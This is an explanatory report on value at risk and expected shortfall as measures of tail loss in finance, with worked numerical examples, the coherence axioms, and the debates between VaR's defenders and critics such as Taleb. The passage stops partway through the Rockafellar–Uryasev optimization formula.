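# Value at risk and expected shortfall as measures of tail loss

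## What value at risk and expected shortfall measure

Value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) are statistics that describe large, rare losses. Banks, insurers and their supervisors use them to reduce a range of possible losses to one amount of money, which often guides how much capital a firm should hold. VaR is the amount that the loss over a stated period will not exceed with a chosen high probability, such as 99%. At that level, ES is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

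Finance long measured risk by variance, the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015) point out in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* that this works only if the variance is finite, and that variance does not distinguish surprising gains from surprising losses. VaR measures only the loss end of the distribution. Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues (2014), in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, date its introduction to around 1994. The present definition of ES first appeared in 2001, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*.

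### Loss distribution, horizon and confidence level

Value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) both summarize a loss distribution, which gives the probabilities of all possible losses over a stated period. Losses count as positive numbers and gains as negative ones. An analyst may build the distribution from past records, a formula fitted to those records, or simulated scenarios. An error in the distribution carries over into both measures.

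The analyst then chooses a time horizon, such as a day, ten days or a year, and a confidence level p, the share of outcomes that lie at or below the cut-off. A VaR figure means little without both. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $10m at the 99% level, and its model is right, it should expect losses above $10m on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If $10m is instead the desk's one-year VaR at 99%, it should expect an annual loss above that amount about once in 100 years.

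The cut-off itself is a quantile. The median is the 50% quantile, because half of all outcomes lie at or below it, and the 99% quantile has 99% of outcomes at or below it. Some distributions have no point with exactly 99% of the probability at or below it, because the cumulative probability jumps past that value. The formal definition deals with this by taking the smallest amount that reaches the required level. For a random loss L,

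$$\text{VaR}_p(L) = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge p\}.$$

ES takes the average of VaR over every level from p up to 100%:

$$\text{ES}_p(L) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \text{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

The integral adds up the quantiles in the tail, and dividing by 1−p, the width of the tail, turns the sum into an average. VaR never falls as the level rises, so ES is at least as large as VaR at the same p. Unlike VaR, ES requires the average loss in the tail to be finite.

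Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, put the difference as two questions about a portfolio. VaR answers the question of what the minimum loss is in the worst 1% of cases, and ES answers the question of what the expected loss is in those same cases. They found it strange that risk managers so often ask about the minimum. Their recipe for estimating both from data is short. Take 1,000 simulated or recorded losses and sort them. The tenth-worst loss estimates VaR at 99%, and the average of the ten worst estimates ES. A bank that already computes VaR therefore has nearly everything it needs for ES, at least as far as computing goes. (How much a mean of ten observations is worth as an estimate is another matter.)

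Notation varies between authors. *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (Assa, Lin and Wang, 2022) labels each measure by its small tail probability, so its "VaR at 1%" is VaR at the 99% level in this report. Acerbi and Tasche also work with profits instead of losses, which reverses the signs.

### A loss with three possible outcomes

Suppose that over the next year a firm will lose nothing with probability 98.5%, $10m with probability 1%, and $1bn with probability 0.5%.

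VaR at 99% is the smallest threshold for which the probability of a loss at or below it is at least 99%. The probability of a loss at or below zero is 98.5%, which is too low. The probability of a loss at or below $10m is 99.5%, so VaR is $10m.

ES at 99% averages over the worst 1% of the distribution. The $1bn outcome fills half of that 1%, and the $10m outcome fills the other half. So

$$\text{ES}_{0.99} = \frac{0.005 \times \$10\text{m} + 0.005 \times \$1{,}000\text{m}}{0.01} = \$505\text{m}.$$

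If the worst loss rises from $1bn to $100bn and the probabilities stay the same, VaR is still $10m, because its calculation doesn't use the size of the worst loss. ES rises to about $50bn. This illustrates the criticism, reported by Emmer and colleagues, that VaR "completely ignores the severity of losses in the far tail".

ES responds to the worst outcomes, but it responds just as strongly to mistakes about them, and these are usually the outcomes an analyst has seen least. Nearly all of the $50bn ES comes from the 0.5% chance of losing $100bn. If the true chance is 0.25%, and the $10m outcome takes up the difference, ES drops to about $25bn while VaR stays the same.

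VaR is also sensitive, in its case to the choice of level p. In the original example it is zero at 98.5%, $10m at 99% and $1bn at 99.6%, so a small change in p can determine whether VaR reflects none of the large loss or all of it. ES rises over the same range without a jump, from $340m at 98.5% to $505m at 99%, $835m at 99.4% and $1bn from 99.5% upwards. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that ES changes continuously with the level for any distribution.

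VaR can also be hard to estimate at a confidence level where it jumps. In this example, the chance that the loss is no more than a given amount is exactly 99.5% for every amount from $10m to just under $1bn. A 99.5% VaR estimate taken from a sorted sample will therefore keep switching between $10m and $1bn, however many observations the analyst adds, while the average of the worst 0.5% of the sample converges to $1bn.

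### Lumpy outcomes and the many names for ES

A common shortcut describes ES as the average of the losses at or above VaR. For a continuous distribution, where no single loss has a probability of its own, the shortcut is correct. In the three-outcome example it gives the wrong answer. Losses of $10m or more have a combined probability of 1.5%, so the shortcut averages over 1.5% of the distribution instead of 1%:

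$$\frac{0.01 \times \$10\text{m} + 0.005 \times \$1{,}000\text{m}}{0.015} = \$340\text{m}.$$

The extra half a percentage point consists entirely of $10m losses, which pull the average down. ES includes only enough of the $10m outcome's probability to fill the worst 1%.

Other texts average only the losses strictly beyond VaR. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) contains a definition of this kind, stated for investment returns. Applied to the example it gives $1bn, because only one outcome lies beyond $10m. At the same 99% level, then, a reader could meet any of these figures:

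| Quantity at the 99% level | Worst loss $1bn | Worst loss $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | $10m | $10m |
| Average of losses at or above VaR | $340m | $33.3bn |
| ES | $505m | $50.0bn |
| Average of losses strictly above VaR | $1bn | $100bn |

Emmer and colleagues give a formula that gets from the shortcut to the true value. Write A for the average of losses at or above VaR. Then

$$\text{ES}_p = A + (A - \text{VaR}_p)\left(\frac{P(L \ge \text{VaR}_p)}{1-p} - 1\right).$$

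Here A is $340m, A minus VaR is $330m, and the last bracket is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The correction is therefore $165m, which brings the total to $505m. When the distribution is continuous, the bracket is zero and so is the correction. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) describes ES more generally as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. In the example, the weights are one half each on $10m and $1bn, which also gives $505m.

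This matters in practice because lumpy distributions are common. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, note that many models use a list of scenarios or a finite sample, and any such model puts a lump of probability on each entry. Acerbi and Tasche give portfolios of untraded loans as another example. On distributions like these, the shortcut can also lose coherence, a set of properties that many theorists require of a risk measure and that ES always has.

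Expected shortfall (ES) has several other names. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the term Rockafellar and Uryasev use in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, their work on portfolio choice. They list mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as further synonyms. Emmer and colleagues add tail value at risk (TVaR) and superquantile. Föllmer and Schied use "average value at risk" (AVaR), according to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017). This is perhaps the most literal name, since the integral above is an average of VaRs. "Tail conditional expectation" (TCE) usually means the shortcut, which came to $340m in the example. Acerbi and Tasche showed that CVaR, as Rockafellar and Uryasev define it for general distributions, is the same as ES, but they preferred "expected shortfall" because the word "conditional" had come from the shortcut.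 Because these names are used loosely, the formula in a document is a safer guide than the name.

### The normal benchmark and fat tails

Most comparisons of the two measures begin with the normal distribution. If losses are normal, the mean and the standard deviation (σ) determine every quantile. VaR at 99% is then 2.326σ above the mean and ES at 97.5% is 2.338σ above it, according to AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*. The market-risk standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) requires banks to use ES at 97.5% instead of VaR at 99%, the previous requirement. For a bank with normally distributed losses, the switch would barely change the measured risk.

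For normally distributed losses, ES is not much higher than VaR at the same confidence level. With a mean of zero, ES at 99% is about 2.67σ, roughly 15% above VaR. The gap narrows as the level rises, because a normal loss that exceeds a high threshold rarely exceeds it by much.

In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme losses become rarer only slowly as they grow. Under a normal distribution, a loss at least 3σ above the mean has a probability of about 1 in 740, and one at least 6σ above it has a probability of about 1 in a billion, so doubling the distance from the mean makes the loss more than a million times rarer. In a fat-tailed distribution, doubling the loss may make it only four times rarer, and each further doubling makes it four times rarer again.

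The tail index, α, measures how fast the decline is. An α of 2 gives the factor of four just described, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Embrechts and colleagues report typical values of 3 to 5 for market returns, so doubling the size of a loss makes it roughly 8 to 32 times rarer. They report 0.5 to 1 for catastrophe insurance, where doubling the size of a loss makes it at most twice as rare. The average loss is then infinite, so ES has no finite value.

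Fat tails widen the gap between VaR and ES. For a standard power-law distribution with α equal to 2, Embrechts and colleagues calculate that ES at 99% is 2.11 times VaR at 99%, and the ratio never drops below 2, however high the level. ES at 97.5% also stops being a close match for VaR at 99%. Assa and colleagues study how wide a tail ES has to cover to equal VaR at 99%. It is about the worst 2.5% for normal losses and about 2.7% for exponential losses, whose tail is somewhat heavier. Their formula gives 4% for a power law with α equal to 2, so ES over the worst 2.5% is about 29% higher than VaR at 99% in that case.

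The three-outcome example does not strictly have a fat tail, because its largest loss is $1bn or $100bn. But it shares the most relevant feature of fat-tailed distributions, a rare loss so large that it dominates the average.

### Three views of the two measures

Specialists disagree about whether to keep VaR. Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, argued in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* that banking regulators should stay with it, because nobody can properly check ES forecasts against the losses that follow. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) contains a related objection, that ES is not the only way to take account of the tail. One could use the median of the tail losses instead of their mean. That median is a quantile, in effect VaR at a higher level, so like VaR it does not depend on how bad the very worst case is.

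Most who compare the two measures prefer expected shortfall (ES) to value at risk (VaR), because they think a measure of tail loss should depend on how large the tail losses are, and because VaR can make a combined portfolio look riskier than the sum of its parts. *PELVE from a regulatory perspective* (Laudagé and Sass, 2025) describes a broad consensus that ES is the more appropriate measure, even though European insurance rules still use VaR.

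There is also a case for relying on neither measure. Embrechts and colleagues accept that ES improves on VaR in some respects, but they warn that it is nearly impossible to estimate either accurately at high confidence levels, and that no single number can describe a tail. They note that when the average loss is infinite, VaR may remain as a measure of "last resort" because, unlike ES, it is still finite.

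## The case for value at risk

VaR began at J.P. Morgan at the end of the 1980s, when Dennis Weatherstone, the new chairman, asked his staff for a daily report that measured and explained the risks of the whole firm. Each trading desk then measured risk in whatever way suited its own market. A bond desk might track how much it would lose if interest rates rose by a hundredth of a percentage point, while a currency desk tracked the size of its net position. Nobody could add these figures together or tell from them which desk was taking the most risk. VaR expresses every desk's risk as an amount of money at the same horizon and probability.

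J.P. Morgan published its method, under the name RiskMetrics, in October 1994, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), which updates the original technical document. Other accounts give 1992, or May 1995, when the bank put the system on the web. The first release consisted of a fifty-page description and a free set of volatilities and correlations for about twenty markets, so a firm without a research department could start calculating value at risk. By mid-1998 the document had grown to almost 300 pages and the data covered 33 countries.

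Supervisors soon accepted VaR models as a basis for bank capital. In January 1997, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules requiring financial firms, and public companies worth more than $2.5bn, to disclose the market risk of their derivatives. GlobalCapital's *VAR*, a trade-press article from that period, calls VaR the leading candidate for summarising many assets in one number. Its reason is the one that had appealed to Weatherstone, that a single figure lets a firm compare traders, portfolios and whole companies on equal terms.

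### Three ways to calculate it

Historical simulation starts from a record of market moves, often the last 250 to 500 trading days. The analyst applies each day's changes in interest rates, exchange rates and share prices to the bank's current portfolio and calculates the resulting gain or loss. With 500 days, the fifth-worst result is the estimate of VaR at 99%. The analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution, but does have to assume that tomorrow will resemble a random day from the record. The estimate also reacts slowly to a crisis, because after two calm years the first week adds only five bad days to the 500.

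The parametric method, also called the variance-covariance method, replaces the record with a formula. RiskMetrics rests on two assumptions, according to MSCI. Returns on the risk factors (the market prices and rates that drive the portfolio) are normal, and the best estimate of their volatility is a moving average that gives recent days the most weight. For daily data the usual RiskMetrics weights are 0.94 on yesterday's estimate of the variance and 0.06 on yesterday's squared return:

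$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.94\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.06\,r_{t-1}^2.$$

If the estimated volatility of a share index is 1% a day and the index then falls by 4%, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 16 = 1.90. Volatility rises to about 1.38%, and the VaR of a holding in the index rises by 38% overnight.

To combine positions, the analyst needs only their standard deviations and correlations. Suppose the daily results of a bond position and a currency position have standard deviations of $3m and $4m, means of zero and no correlation. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of 3² + 4², or $5m, so VaR at 99% is 2.326 × $5m = $11.6m. The VaRs of the two positions calculated separately add up to $16.3m.

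The formula is fast, but it treats the value of every position as a straight-line function of market prices, which is not true of options. If a trader has sold options and hedged them against small price moves, the formula can give a risk close to zero even though a large move could cause heavy losses.

Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem. A computer draws thousands of market scenarios from an assumed distribution, reprices every position in each, and sorts the results. MSCI describes the method as more exact than the formula but more burdensome. Its accuracy still depends on the assumed distribution. If the tails of that distribution are too thin, drawing more scenarios makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

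Critics often confuse VaR with the methods used to compute it, and believe that refuting one refutes the other. MSCI complained in 2001 that practitioners had come to treat VaR, the variance-covariance method and RiskMetrics as the same thing. The objection that VaR captures only linear positions, for example, applies to the classic RiskMetrics formula, and a bank can avoid this problem by switching to Monte Carlo, but an objection to using a percentile applies however the bank computes VaR.

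### Existence, simplicity and robustness

VaR, unlike ES, is finite for every loss distribution and every confidence level p below 100%. As x grows, the probability of a loss no larger than x approaches 1, so it must reach p at some finite x.

VaR is also easy to explain. A company treasurer who tells the board that the firm uses derivatives only to hedge has told it very little, since people stretch the word "hedge" to cover almost any trade. If the treasurer reports a one-month VaR of $5m at 95%, the board can compare that with the firm's cash, and can later count how often losses went above it. (Checking forecasts in this way is easier for VaR than for ES.)

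The more technical argument is that a single extreme loss affects VaR much less than ES. Suppose the ten worst of 1,000 recorded losses run from $10m to $30m and average $18m. VaR at 99% is $10m and ES is $18m. If a $1bn loss replaces one ordinary day in the record, the old ninth-worst loss, say $11m, becomes the tenth-worst and therefore the new VaR, while ES rises to $117m. If the new loss is $10bn instead, VaR is still $11m and ES is just over $1bn.

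*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo, 2010) formalizes the robustness of a risk estimate by studying how far it moves when a new data point enters the sample. When estimated from historical data, VaR is robust in this sense and ES is not. The paper also shows a general conflict between this kind of robustness and subadditivity, the requirement that combining portfolios never raises the measured risk above the sum of their separate risks.

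The result for VaR holds only if the quantile is unique. This rules out cases like the 99.5% level in the three-outcome example, where the estimate keeps switching between $10m and $1bn. Emmer and colleagues point out that robustness also depends on the estimation method. If the analyst in the earlier example fits a normal distribution to the 1,000 losses, the single $1bn loss inflates the standard deviation and raises VaR from around $10m to more than $70m. Historical VaR is therefore much more robust than the formula that RiskMetrics made popular.

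Emmer and colleagues also doubt that this is the right kind of robustness to want. Very large losses in finance and insurance are usually real, not recording errors. Insurers may even measure large claims more accurately than small ones, because they watch them more closely. Emmer and colleagues therefore prefer a test based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in losses that turns one distribution into another. Under this test, a small chance of a huge loss counts as a big change if it adds a lot to the average, so a robust measure may respond strongly to it. In their view, both ES and VaR pass this test.

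An estimate that hardly moves in response to an extreme data point is good if the point is an error, such as a misplaced decimal, but if the market really did crash, the estimate leaves out the most informative day in the record.

### When VaR respects diversification

VaR is not subadditive in general, as textbook counterexamples with defaulting bonds show. Its defenders reply that such failures are rare in the portfolios for which banks mostly use it. Two mathematical results support this claim under different conditions.

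One concerns elliptical distributions, a family named after the shape of their contours of equal probability. It includes the multivariate normal distribution and the multivariate Student t, which has fat tails. If the losses on a set of assets are jointly elliptical, every portfolio of those assets has a loss distribution of the same shape, differing only in its centre μ and its scale σ. So

$$\text{VaR}_p(L) = \mu + \sigma z_p,$$

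where z_p is the same number for every portfolio. Centres simply add up when portfolios combine. Scales behave like standard deviations, so the scale of the total is never more than the sum of the separate scales. As long as z_p is not negative, which holds for any p of 50% or more, VaR is subadditive.

This result covers every confidence level that a bank would use, but it requires symmetric losses and positions that are linear in the underlying assets. Loans and options don't meet these requirements. The result is also weaker support for VaR than it first appears, because ES is also μ plus a constant times σ, though the constant is different. The two measures therefore rank portfolios with equal means in the same order. VaR works well here, but a bank would have little reason to care which measure it used.

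The other result covers losses with fatter tails than the normal distribution. *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity* (Jón Daníelsson and co-authors, 2013) shows that VaR is subadditive sufficiently far in the tail if losses jointly follow power laws with a tail index α above 1, which makes their means finite. This holds even if the losses depend on each other.

The case of two independent losses with the same power-law tail shows why 1 is the dividing line. Far in the tail, the sum of the two exceeds a high threshold almost only when one of them does so alone, and either could be the one. The probability that the sum exceeds the threshold is therefore about twice the probability for a single loss. With a power law, doubling the probability at a given threshold is equivalent to multiplying the quantile by 2 to the power 1/α:

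$$\text{VaR}_p(L_1 + L_2) \approx 2^{1/\alpha}\,\text{VaR}_p(L_1).$$

Subadditivity requires the multiple to be no more than 2. With α equal to 3, a plausible value for market returns, the multiple is 1.26, so diversification has a large benefit. With α equal to 0.5, at the bottom of the range that Embrechts and colleagues report for catastrophe insurance, it is 4, so the VaR of the two risks together is twice the sum of their separate VaRs.

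The theorem holds only "sufficiently far in the tail", but it does not say how far that is, and 99% may not be high enough. Nor does it cover a loan that can lose no more than its principal, because such a loan doesn't have a power-law tail. Daníelsson and his co-authors also warn that historical simulation can produce violations of subadditivity even when the true VaR is subadditive, because each estimate lands on one of a few widely spaced extreme losses. These results make a good case for VaR on a desk that trades shares or currencies, but a weak one for a loan book or a catastrophe insurer.

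### Median shortfall

In *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords* (2013), Steven Kou, Xianhua Peng and Chris Heyde question whether a regulator should demand subadditivity. A regulator has to apply one rule to many firms whose models differ, and the data are seldom enough to tell which model of the tail is right. They argue that the regulator's risk measure should therefore change little when the model or the data change slightly. They would require subadditivity only for comonotonic losses, which all rise and fall with one common factor, as the losses on a share and on a call option on that share do. VaR meets this weaker requirement because the VaR of the total of comonotonic losses equals the sum of their VaRs.

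They can also answer the complaint that VaR takes no account of the tail, by offering median shortfall, the median of the tail losses. Half of the tail lies above it, so

$$\text{MS}_p(L) = \text{VaR}_{(1+p)/2}(L).$$

Median shortfall at 99% is VaR at 99.5%, so a bank can compute it with the software it already has. Like VaR, it is robust, simple to check and finite even when the mean is infinite. For a pure power law with tail exponent α, median shortfall is 2^(1/α) times VaR at the same level. When α is 2, median shortfall is 1.41 times VaR and ES is twice VaR. When α is 0.5, median shortfall is four times VaR and ES is infinite.

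The adequacy of median shortfall as a tail measure is debatable. It does reflect how quickly losses grow past the VaR threshold, as the factor of four shows. But the original objection to VaR still applies at the higher confidence level. In the three-outcome example, median shortfall is $10m if the $1bn loss has a probability of 0.4%, and $1bn if the probability is 0.6%. If the worst loss then grows to $100bn, median shortfall stays at $10m in the first case and rises to $100bn in the second. A supervisor who worries about the typical bad outcome may accept this, but one who has to pay for the worst outcomes probably will not.

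### The Taleb–Jorion exchange

The best-known early argument over VaR took place in the magazine Derivatives Strategy. It began with a 1996 interview, *The World According to Nassim Taleb*, in which Taleb, then an options trader, attacked the analogy between finance and engineering. He said that engineers can rely on models because the models capture physical relationships very well, whereas models in the social sciences make strong assumptions and serve a different purpose.

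Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard book on VaR, replied in 1997. He had already conceded in *Risk2* (1996) that VaR figures contain estimation error, but still called VaR an indispensable tool. In his reply, he said that VaR gives managers a rough idea of the size of their bets and was never meant to describe the worst possible outcome. He argued that several disasters of the period had happened because senior people had never asked for such an estimate. His leading example was Orange County in California, which lost about $1.6bn on a leveraged bond portfolio in 1994. He also thought that calculating VaR was useful in itself because it forced a firm to examine its exposures, though he said other methods should supplement the figure.

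Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, agreed with Jorion on many points but rejected his conclusion. He called VaR "potentially dangerous malpractice" and wanted firms to suspend it. He wrote that Orange County's problem was excessive leverage, which simple arithmetic could have revealed without any probabilities. If a firm borrows until its positions are ten times its capital, a 10% fall in their value can bankrupt it.

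Taleb argued that VaR depends on volatility, which is too unstable to forecast. Jorion had claimed that analysts can estimate daily volatility much more precisely than daily returns. Taleb answered that, in his observation, the one-week volatility of volatility is generally 5 to 50 times higher than the one-week volatility. He also argued that VaR is very sensitive to errors in the model, and that each added security makes it more so. In portfolios of 75 securities he had often seen moves of seven or more standard deviations, even in quiet markets. Under a normal distribution, a loss of that size has a probability of about 1 in 780 billion, or once in roughly three billion years of trading days. He listed seven years between 1985 and 1995 in which, he said, events had falsified the method.

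This is strong evidence against assuming a normal distribution with volatilities taken from recent data, as RiskMetrics does, but not against measuring risk with quantiles. Taleb conceded that VaR would be "a wonderful measurement" if anyone had suitable models and knew their parameters. A defender of VaR can accept everything he says about seven-standard-deviation days and switch to a fat-tailed model.

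Taleb also had an answer to that, and it is harder to rebut. People adapt to the last crisis, so the next one takes a different form. Bonds rallied sharply in the crash of 1987, and traders who had learned to expect this were caught out in the smaller crash of 1989 (Taleb says he was one of them). He compares fattening the tails after each surprise to building another Maginot line. If he is right, no statistic based on past frequencies can give a reliable tail probability, and ES has the same problem as VaR. He proposed that risk managers list specific crises and the loss in each, without attaching probabilities.

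A list of possible crises is useful, and a bank can keep one next to its VaR report, but as a replacement for VaR, it lacks probabilities. A manager who must divide limited capital between two desks needs some view of how likely their crises are, and the list leaves that judgement unstated. Taleb would presumably answer that an unstated guess does less harm than a precise-looking wrong one, because fewer people will rely on it when borrowing. He thought bankers would point to their VaR figures after a collapse as proof that they had been careful.

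### The charge of false comfort after 2008

The financial crisis seemed to confirm that prediction. In 2008 David Einhorn of the hedge fund Greenlight Capital compared VaR to an airbag that works all the time except in a crash. He argued that it gave senior managers and supervisors a false sense of security. Joe Nocera brought the dispute to a general audience in January 2009 with *Risk Mismanagement*, an article in the New York Times Magazine.

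Most of the risk experts Nocera spoke to defended VaR. Crossing Wall Street's *The Strange Death of Risk Management*, a blog post that excerpts Nocera's article, quotes one who complained that people had become overzealous, stopped being careful and taken on too much leverage. He called the crisis a failure of management more than of risk management, and added, "You can't blame math." Others told Nocera that managing the ordinary 99% of outcomes is valuable, even without control over the last 1%. Taleb thought a measure that left out that 1% did active harm.

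Nocera's main example in VaR's favour was Goldman Sachs. In December 2006 the bank's risk indicators, including VaR, began to look abnormal, and its mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. Executives met, examined the positions and cut the bank's exposure well before the market collapsed. This is a fair example of a firm using VaR as its defenders recommend, though the daily losses alone might have been enough to prompt the meeting.

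Defenders of value at risk also blamed the data. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 2008 that models fitted to periods of stress would have produced much higher capital requirements. Naked Capitalism (2009), a finance blog, called this plain wrong, arguing that long records confirm that market risks are not normally distributed and that more data cannot repair a model that assumes they are. This criticism is sound for the parametric method but does not apply to historical simulation, which does not assume normality and would have given higher figures if its data window had included a worse decade.

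The reply that firms misused VaR answers some of the other charges well. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* accuses firms of moving their confidence level from 99% to 95% during the crisis. For normal losses with a mean of zero, that cuts the reported figure by 29% without any change in the portfolio. But a firm could lower its reported ES in the same way. MSCI had also warned users of VaR, seven years before the crisis, that a single statistic from a single model is inadequate, and it treated stress tests as a necessary complement.

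Using VaR better does less to answer the objection in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012), which appeared when JP Morgan, the creator of RiskMetrics, disclosed a trading loss of about $2bn. The article argues that VaR leaves out the part of the distribution that will bankrupt a leveraged firm. This is true even if a bank chooses a sensible confidence level, includes years of crisis in its data and estimates its 99% VaR perfectly.

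## The case for expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) includes in its average the losses that can bankrupt a leveraged firm. The theoretical case for ES, however, began with a different weakness of VaR, its treatment of combined portfolios. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have and called any measure with all four "coherent". The paper used this standard to examine the methods of the day, including VaR and the margin rules of exchanges and US securities regulators.

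### The four coherence axioms

Write ρ(L) for the capital that a regulator would require against a random loss L.

Monotonicity means that if L₁ is no larger than L₂ in every possible outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). The standard deviation violates this condition. A free lottery ticket can't lose money, but it has a positive standard deviation, while holding nothing has a standard deviation of zero. A regulator who set capital requirements by standard deviation would therefore require someone who accepted the ticket to hold more capital than someone who held nothing.

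Translation invariance means that ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a for any fixed amount a. An extra loss of $1m that is sure to occur raises the capital requirement by $1m, and setting aside $1m of cash lowers it by $1m. A regulator can therefore read ρ(L) as an amount of capital, not just a score, because a firm that sets aside exactly ρ(L) has a remaining requirement of zero.

Positive homogeneity means that ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for any positive λ, so a firm that doubles every position needs twice the capital. The capital requirement also doesn't depend on whether the firm keeps its accounts in dollars or in cents.

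A risk measure ρ is subadditive if ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) for any losses L₁ and L₂. Without this property, a firm could sometimes lower its capital requirement by dividing its assets between two companies. Subadditivity also lets a bank delegate risk limits. If each of ten desks stays within a limit of $5m, the bank's total measured risk is at most $50m, however the desks' losses are correlated.

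VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth.

### Two bonds

Suppose two bonds default independently, and each loses 100 over the next year with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Each bond alone loses nothing with probability 96%, which is more than 95%, so its VaR at 95% is 0.

For the two bonds together, the probabilities are

$$P(0) = 0.96^2 = 0.9216, \quad P(100) = 2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.0768, \quad P(200) = 0.04^2 = 0.0016.$$

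The combined position has a 92.16% probability of no loss, which is below 95%. The probability of losing 100 or less is 92.16% + 7.68% = 99.84%, so the combined 95% VaR is 100, while the separate VaRs add up to 0.

For ES, take the worst 5% of outcomes. With one bond, these are the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which nothing happens:

$$\text{ES}_{0.95} = \frac{0.04 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 0}{0.05} = 80.$$

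With both bonds, they are the 0.16% in which both default and 4.84% in which one does:

$$\text{ES}_{0.95} = \frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2.$$

This is well below 80 + 80 = 160.

| Measure at 95% | One bond | Two separate figures added | Both bonds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ES | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| Average of losses at or above VaR | 4 | 8 | 102.0 |

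The last row shows the common shortcut for ES, which violates subadditivity here as badly as VaR does. The shortcut averages all outcomes at or above VaR. Since a single bond has a VaR of 0, that average covers the whole distribution instead of the worst 5%. Acerbi and Tasche found the same failure in a version of the example where the two bonds never default together.

The middle column also gives the figures for putting the full 200 into a single bond. An investor who wants to minimize VaR would therefore choose one bond over two. If the 200 is spread over 100 independent bonds of the same kind, the probability that more than seven default is just under 5%, so VaR is 14, still higher than the 0 for one bond. ES falls from 160 with one bond to 103.2 with two and about 17 with a hundred.

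The example depends on the confidence level. At 97%, the VaR is 100 for each bond and also for the pair, so the problem disappears. Two independent bonds of this kind cause a violation at 95% only if each has a default probability between about 2.5% and 5%, and at 99% only if it is between about 0.5% and 1%. But a bank with thousands of loans is likely to have some in the relevant range, whichever level it uses.

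### Why combining portfolios never raises ES above the sum

Embrechts and Wang (2015) wrote *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* for teachers because, they said, many risk professionals know that ES is subadditive but not why. One of the seven proofs needs almost no mathematics.

Suppose a bank has a list of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, with the loss on its shares and the loss on its loans in each. To find ES at 99% for the two together, it picks the ten scenarios with the largest combined losses and takes the average. Now consider only the shares in those ten scenarios. Their average loss there cannot exceed the average over the ten scenarios that are worst for shares, because no other set of ten has a higher average. The same is true of the loans. Adding the two gives

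$$\text{ES}(\text{shares} + \text{loans}) \le \text{ES}(\text{shares}) + \text{ES}(\text{loans}).$$

The argument doesn't assume anything about correlations or the shape of the distribution. It doesn't work for VaR, which uses only the tenth-worst scenario. In the tenth-worst scenario for the combination, the shares may well lose more than they do in their own tenth-worst scenario. Embrechts and Wang extend the proof to general distributions by approximating them with longer and longer lists. (If either portfolio has an infinite ES, the inequality is true but useless.)

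Another way to see the result is to imagine a pessimist who can make any outcome up to 1/(1−p) times as likely as before, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. ES is the highest expected loss the pessimist can produce. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (Herdegen and Munari, 2023) proves this using only basic properties of quantiles.

At the 95% level, the pessimist can multiply a probability by at most 20. For a single bond, the pessimist raises the default probability from 4% to 80%, which makes the expected loss 80. For the pair, the pessimist raises the probability of a double default from 0.16% to 3.2% and assigns the other 96.8% to a single default. The expected loss is 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2, as before. Expected shortfall is subadditive because the pessimist can choose the worst probabilities for each portfolio separately, but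 must use one set for the combined portfolio.

Artzner and colleagues had already shown that every coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss across some set of probability models. A regulator who accepts the four axioms is therefore in effect choosing a set of models and requiring capital for that loss. With expected shortfall, the confidence level determines how far those models may depart from the original one.

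### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

ES also has a practical advantage for investors who want to reduce tail risk, and not only measure it. It comes from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\text{ES}_p(L) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{E[\max(L-c,\,0)]}{1-p} \right\}.$$

One can think of c as a reserve. The firm pays c now, and pays a penalty of 1/(1−p) dollars, or $20 at the 95% level, for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the reserve. Adding $1 to the reserve costs $1 and saves, on average, $20 times the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve. This is worthwhile as long as that probability is above 5%, so the best reserve is VaR. The total expected cost at that reserve is ES.

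For the two bonds together, the expected cost is 8/0.05 = 160 with a reserve of 0. A reserve of 100 leaves only the double default not fully covered, and the expected cost is 100 + 0.16/0.05 = 103.2. With a reserve of 200, it is 200. The expected cost is lowest with a reserve of 100, which is the pair's VaR.

The benefit of the formula is that an investor can minimize ES without first working out which scenarios belong to the tail. Suppose there are n equally likely scenarios, and the loss in scenario i is Lᵢ, a weighted sum of the investor's holdings. The investor then chooses the holdings, the reserve c and one extra variable uᵢ per scenario in order to

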